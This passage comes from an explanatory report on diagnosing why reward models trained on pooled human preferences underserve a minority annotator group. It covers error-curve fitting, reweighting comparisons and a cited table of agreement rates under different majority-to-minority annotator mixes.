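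A shortfall can have more than one cause, and if it remains after every change, that would suggest a different cause, such as poor labels. The last row of the table is a realistic possibility because Christian and colleagues found inherited leanings that persisted after training on tens of thousands of comparisons.

The second series also shows how much more data is worth buying. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* suggests fitting a curve to each group's error:

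error = α · n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples from the group and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose the model disagrees with B on 40% of judgements after 1,000 comparisons, 36% after 4,000 and 34% after 16,000. The improvement halves each time the data quadruple, so the error is heading for 32%. If B's ceiling is 70%, at least 30% is unavoidable, which leaves 2 points that more data of the same kind won't remove. The 2018 paper cautions that δ is hard to estimate from small samples, so the auditor should treat such a forecast as rough.

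A cheaper test is to give each of B's existing comparisons more weight. If B supplies 20% of the data, a weight of 2.67 per comparison raises its share of the total weight to 40% without adding any examples. If that helps B as much as collecting new judgements does, B was held back by its small share of the weight rather than by a lack of examples.

Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have come closest to running this diagnostic. They trained a single reward model on four mixtures of data from two simulated groups.

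| Majority to minority annotators | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in agreement with the minority happened between the first two rows, as the pooling formula predicts if the groups have opposite preferences on many pairs and the minority loses its influence soon after it falls below half of the data. At 10 to 1, the model agreed with the minority less than 50% of the time. A lack of examples would normally leave agreement near 50%, so the lower figure suggests that the groups' preferences conflict.

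The table also implies that equal shares would slightly lower overall agreement if the users were split 10 to 1. The balanced model would agree with 67.1% of their choices, compared with 68.9% for the skewed one. Agreement would rise by 28 points for the minority and fall by 5 points for the majority.

But these preferences came from GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to give the two groups different tastes. They also didn't estimate ceilings, repeat the test with another base model, or separate the effect of fewer votes from that of fewer examples. Oh and colleagues retrained on real people's choices, one country at a time, which corresponds to the 100% end of the first series. Without the intermediate shares, we can't tell why retraining helped in Mexico but not in Australia.

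Nobody appears to have run the full diagnostic on real people's preferences. The shared prompts in Community Alignment could supply much of the data. An auditor could set some of them aside for testing, collect more votes on those, and vary the mix of annotators in the rest. With five mixes, two base models and three repeats of each combination, the first series would take 30 training runs.
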